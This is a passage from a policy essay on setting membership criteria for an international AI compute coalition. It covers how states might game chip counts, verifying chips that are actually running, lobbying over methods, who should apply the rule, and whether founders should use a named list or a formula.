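A rich state could try to qualify by buying chips. Epoch AI lists an H100 at $25,000, so 2.2 million would cost $55 billion, before buildings and power. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, calls the American approvals a blueprint for any nation that wants its own AI infrastructure, so other governments may follow the Gulf's example.

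A state that holds 5 percent of the world's chips could host dangerous training runs whatever its reason for buying them, so buying chips to qualify is not always gaming the rule. The coalition mainly needs to guard against purchases timed for the count. It could set a qualifying date earlier than the rule's publication, as the nuclear treaty did, and average later counts over two years. A cut-off based on share of the world's chips also helps, because a buyer would have to keep spending to stay above it as the world total grows.

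Announcing capacity is much easier than building it. Epoch AI's cluster data lists one planned Saudi site at 5.1 million H100-equivalents, with a note that its planned year is "a very rough guess". *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia's Humain has procured 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At two and a half H100s each, that is 45,000 H100-equivalents, less than a hundredth of the planned site's capacity.

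The remedy is to count only chips that inspectors or electricity records show to be running. This could disadvantage states that build quickly. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds that major projects move fastest in the United States and the Emirates, so an Emirati plan may deserve more credit than a German one. But a yearly count would recognise the Emirati chips soon after they were switched on, without anyone having to judge the plan.

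Governments can also lobby over methods, as South Korea did when it asked Stanford to recount its models, or promote a more flattering index. The National (2026) reported that the Emirates again came first in Microsoft's ranking of AI adoption in more than 100 countries. That ranking measures how people use AI, so it would be weak evidence of who can build or block it. Founders could limit such lobbying by fixing the data source, unit and cut-off date before anyone calculates the results. They should then invite corrections from every candidate at the same time, so that a government with more staff has less of an advantage.

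If membership brings inspections or limits on training, some states will want to fail the test. They could hide chips, rent them abroad or leave smuggled ones out of their declarations. The coalition should compare each state's declaration with exporters' records, and count a state as qualifying if it falls below the threshold only because its chip count is uncertain.

### Who should apply the rule

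The founders have the strongest claim to make the first decision, because no government can be forced into a coalition with states it rejects. But they would be judging their own qualifications, and later their rivals'. Colodenco and her co-authors quote a description of the result at the IMF, where "veto power is used to protect veto power."

A technical secretariat could collect confidential figures and apply the same method to everyone. But the founders would have to create it first, so it could take over only at the first review. Its staff would also depend on the members for money. And some questions are legal or political rather than technical, such as whether Germany could stop Zeiss from supplying mirrors to ASML.

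An outside body could start at once and would have less reason to favour a member, but there are few independent sources. Stanford HAI, the Federal Reserve, TRG Datacenters and Europe 2031 all use data from Epoch AI, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it appears. Epoch AI is American, which Beijing might find hard to accept, and it has no right to inspect data centres.

Founders could choose the first members using published outside estimates, and a secretariat could run the later counts with access to members' records. Members could overrule the secretariat only by a large majority and with written reasons. The state whose place was in question would have no vote. Large states may refuse that last condition because it removes the protection of a veto.

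### A short list or a formula

A named list is a good option when so few states are plausible candidates. Governments could agree on one in weeks, without settling how Chinese chips compare with H100s or how long it would take to replace Japanese photoresists. A list can also be more honest than a formula. The IMF's first formula was in effect a list of agreed shares, with variables added to make it look neutral.

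Supporters of a formula can reply that it gives newcomers a way in and makes favouritism visible. Because the IMF publishes its calculations, anyone can see that China's quota is 8.2 percentage points below its calculated share. A state excluded from a bare list would have no comparable evidence to cite. A list would also give the founders no reason to remove a member whose importance had faded.

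The list is a better choice than a formula for the founding. The six leading states in the illustrative scores are the same under every set of weights, so negotiators would spend months arguing over numbers that mostly confirm what they already know. The founders should still publish the tests they used and explain each choice, including any exception they made for political reasons.

The treaty could make founding privileges expire after two years unless the members voted to renew them, using the secretariat's latest figures. An ordinary review clause would be too weak, because members who stood to lose their seats could block any change. With an expiry date, they would have to win a vote to keep their privileges. The agreement's limits and inspections should continue whatever the outcome, so that a failed vote did not free anyone to resume a forbidden training run.
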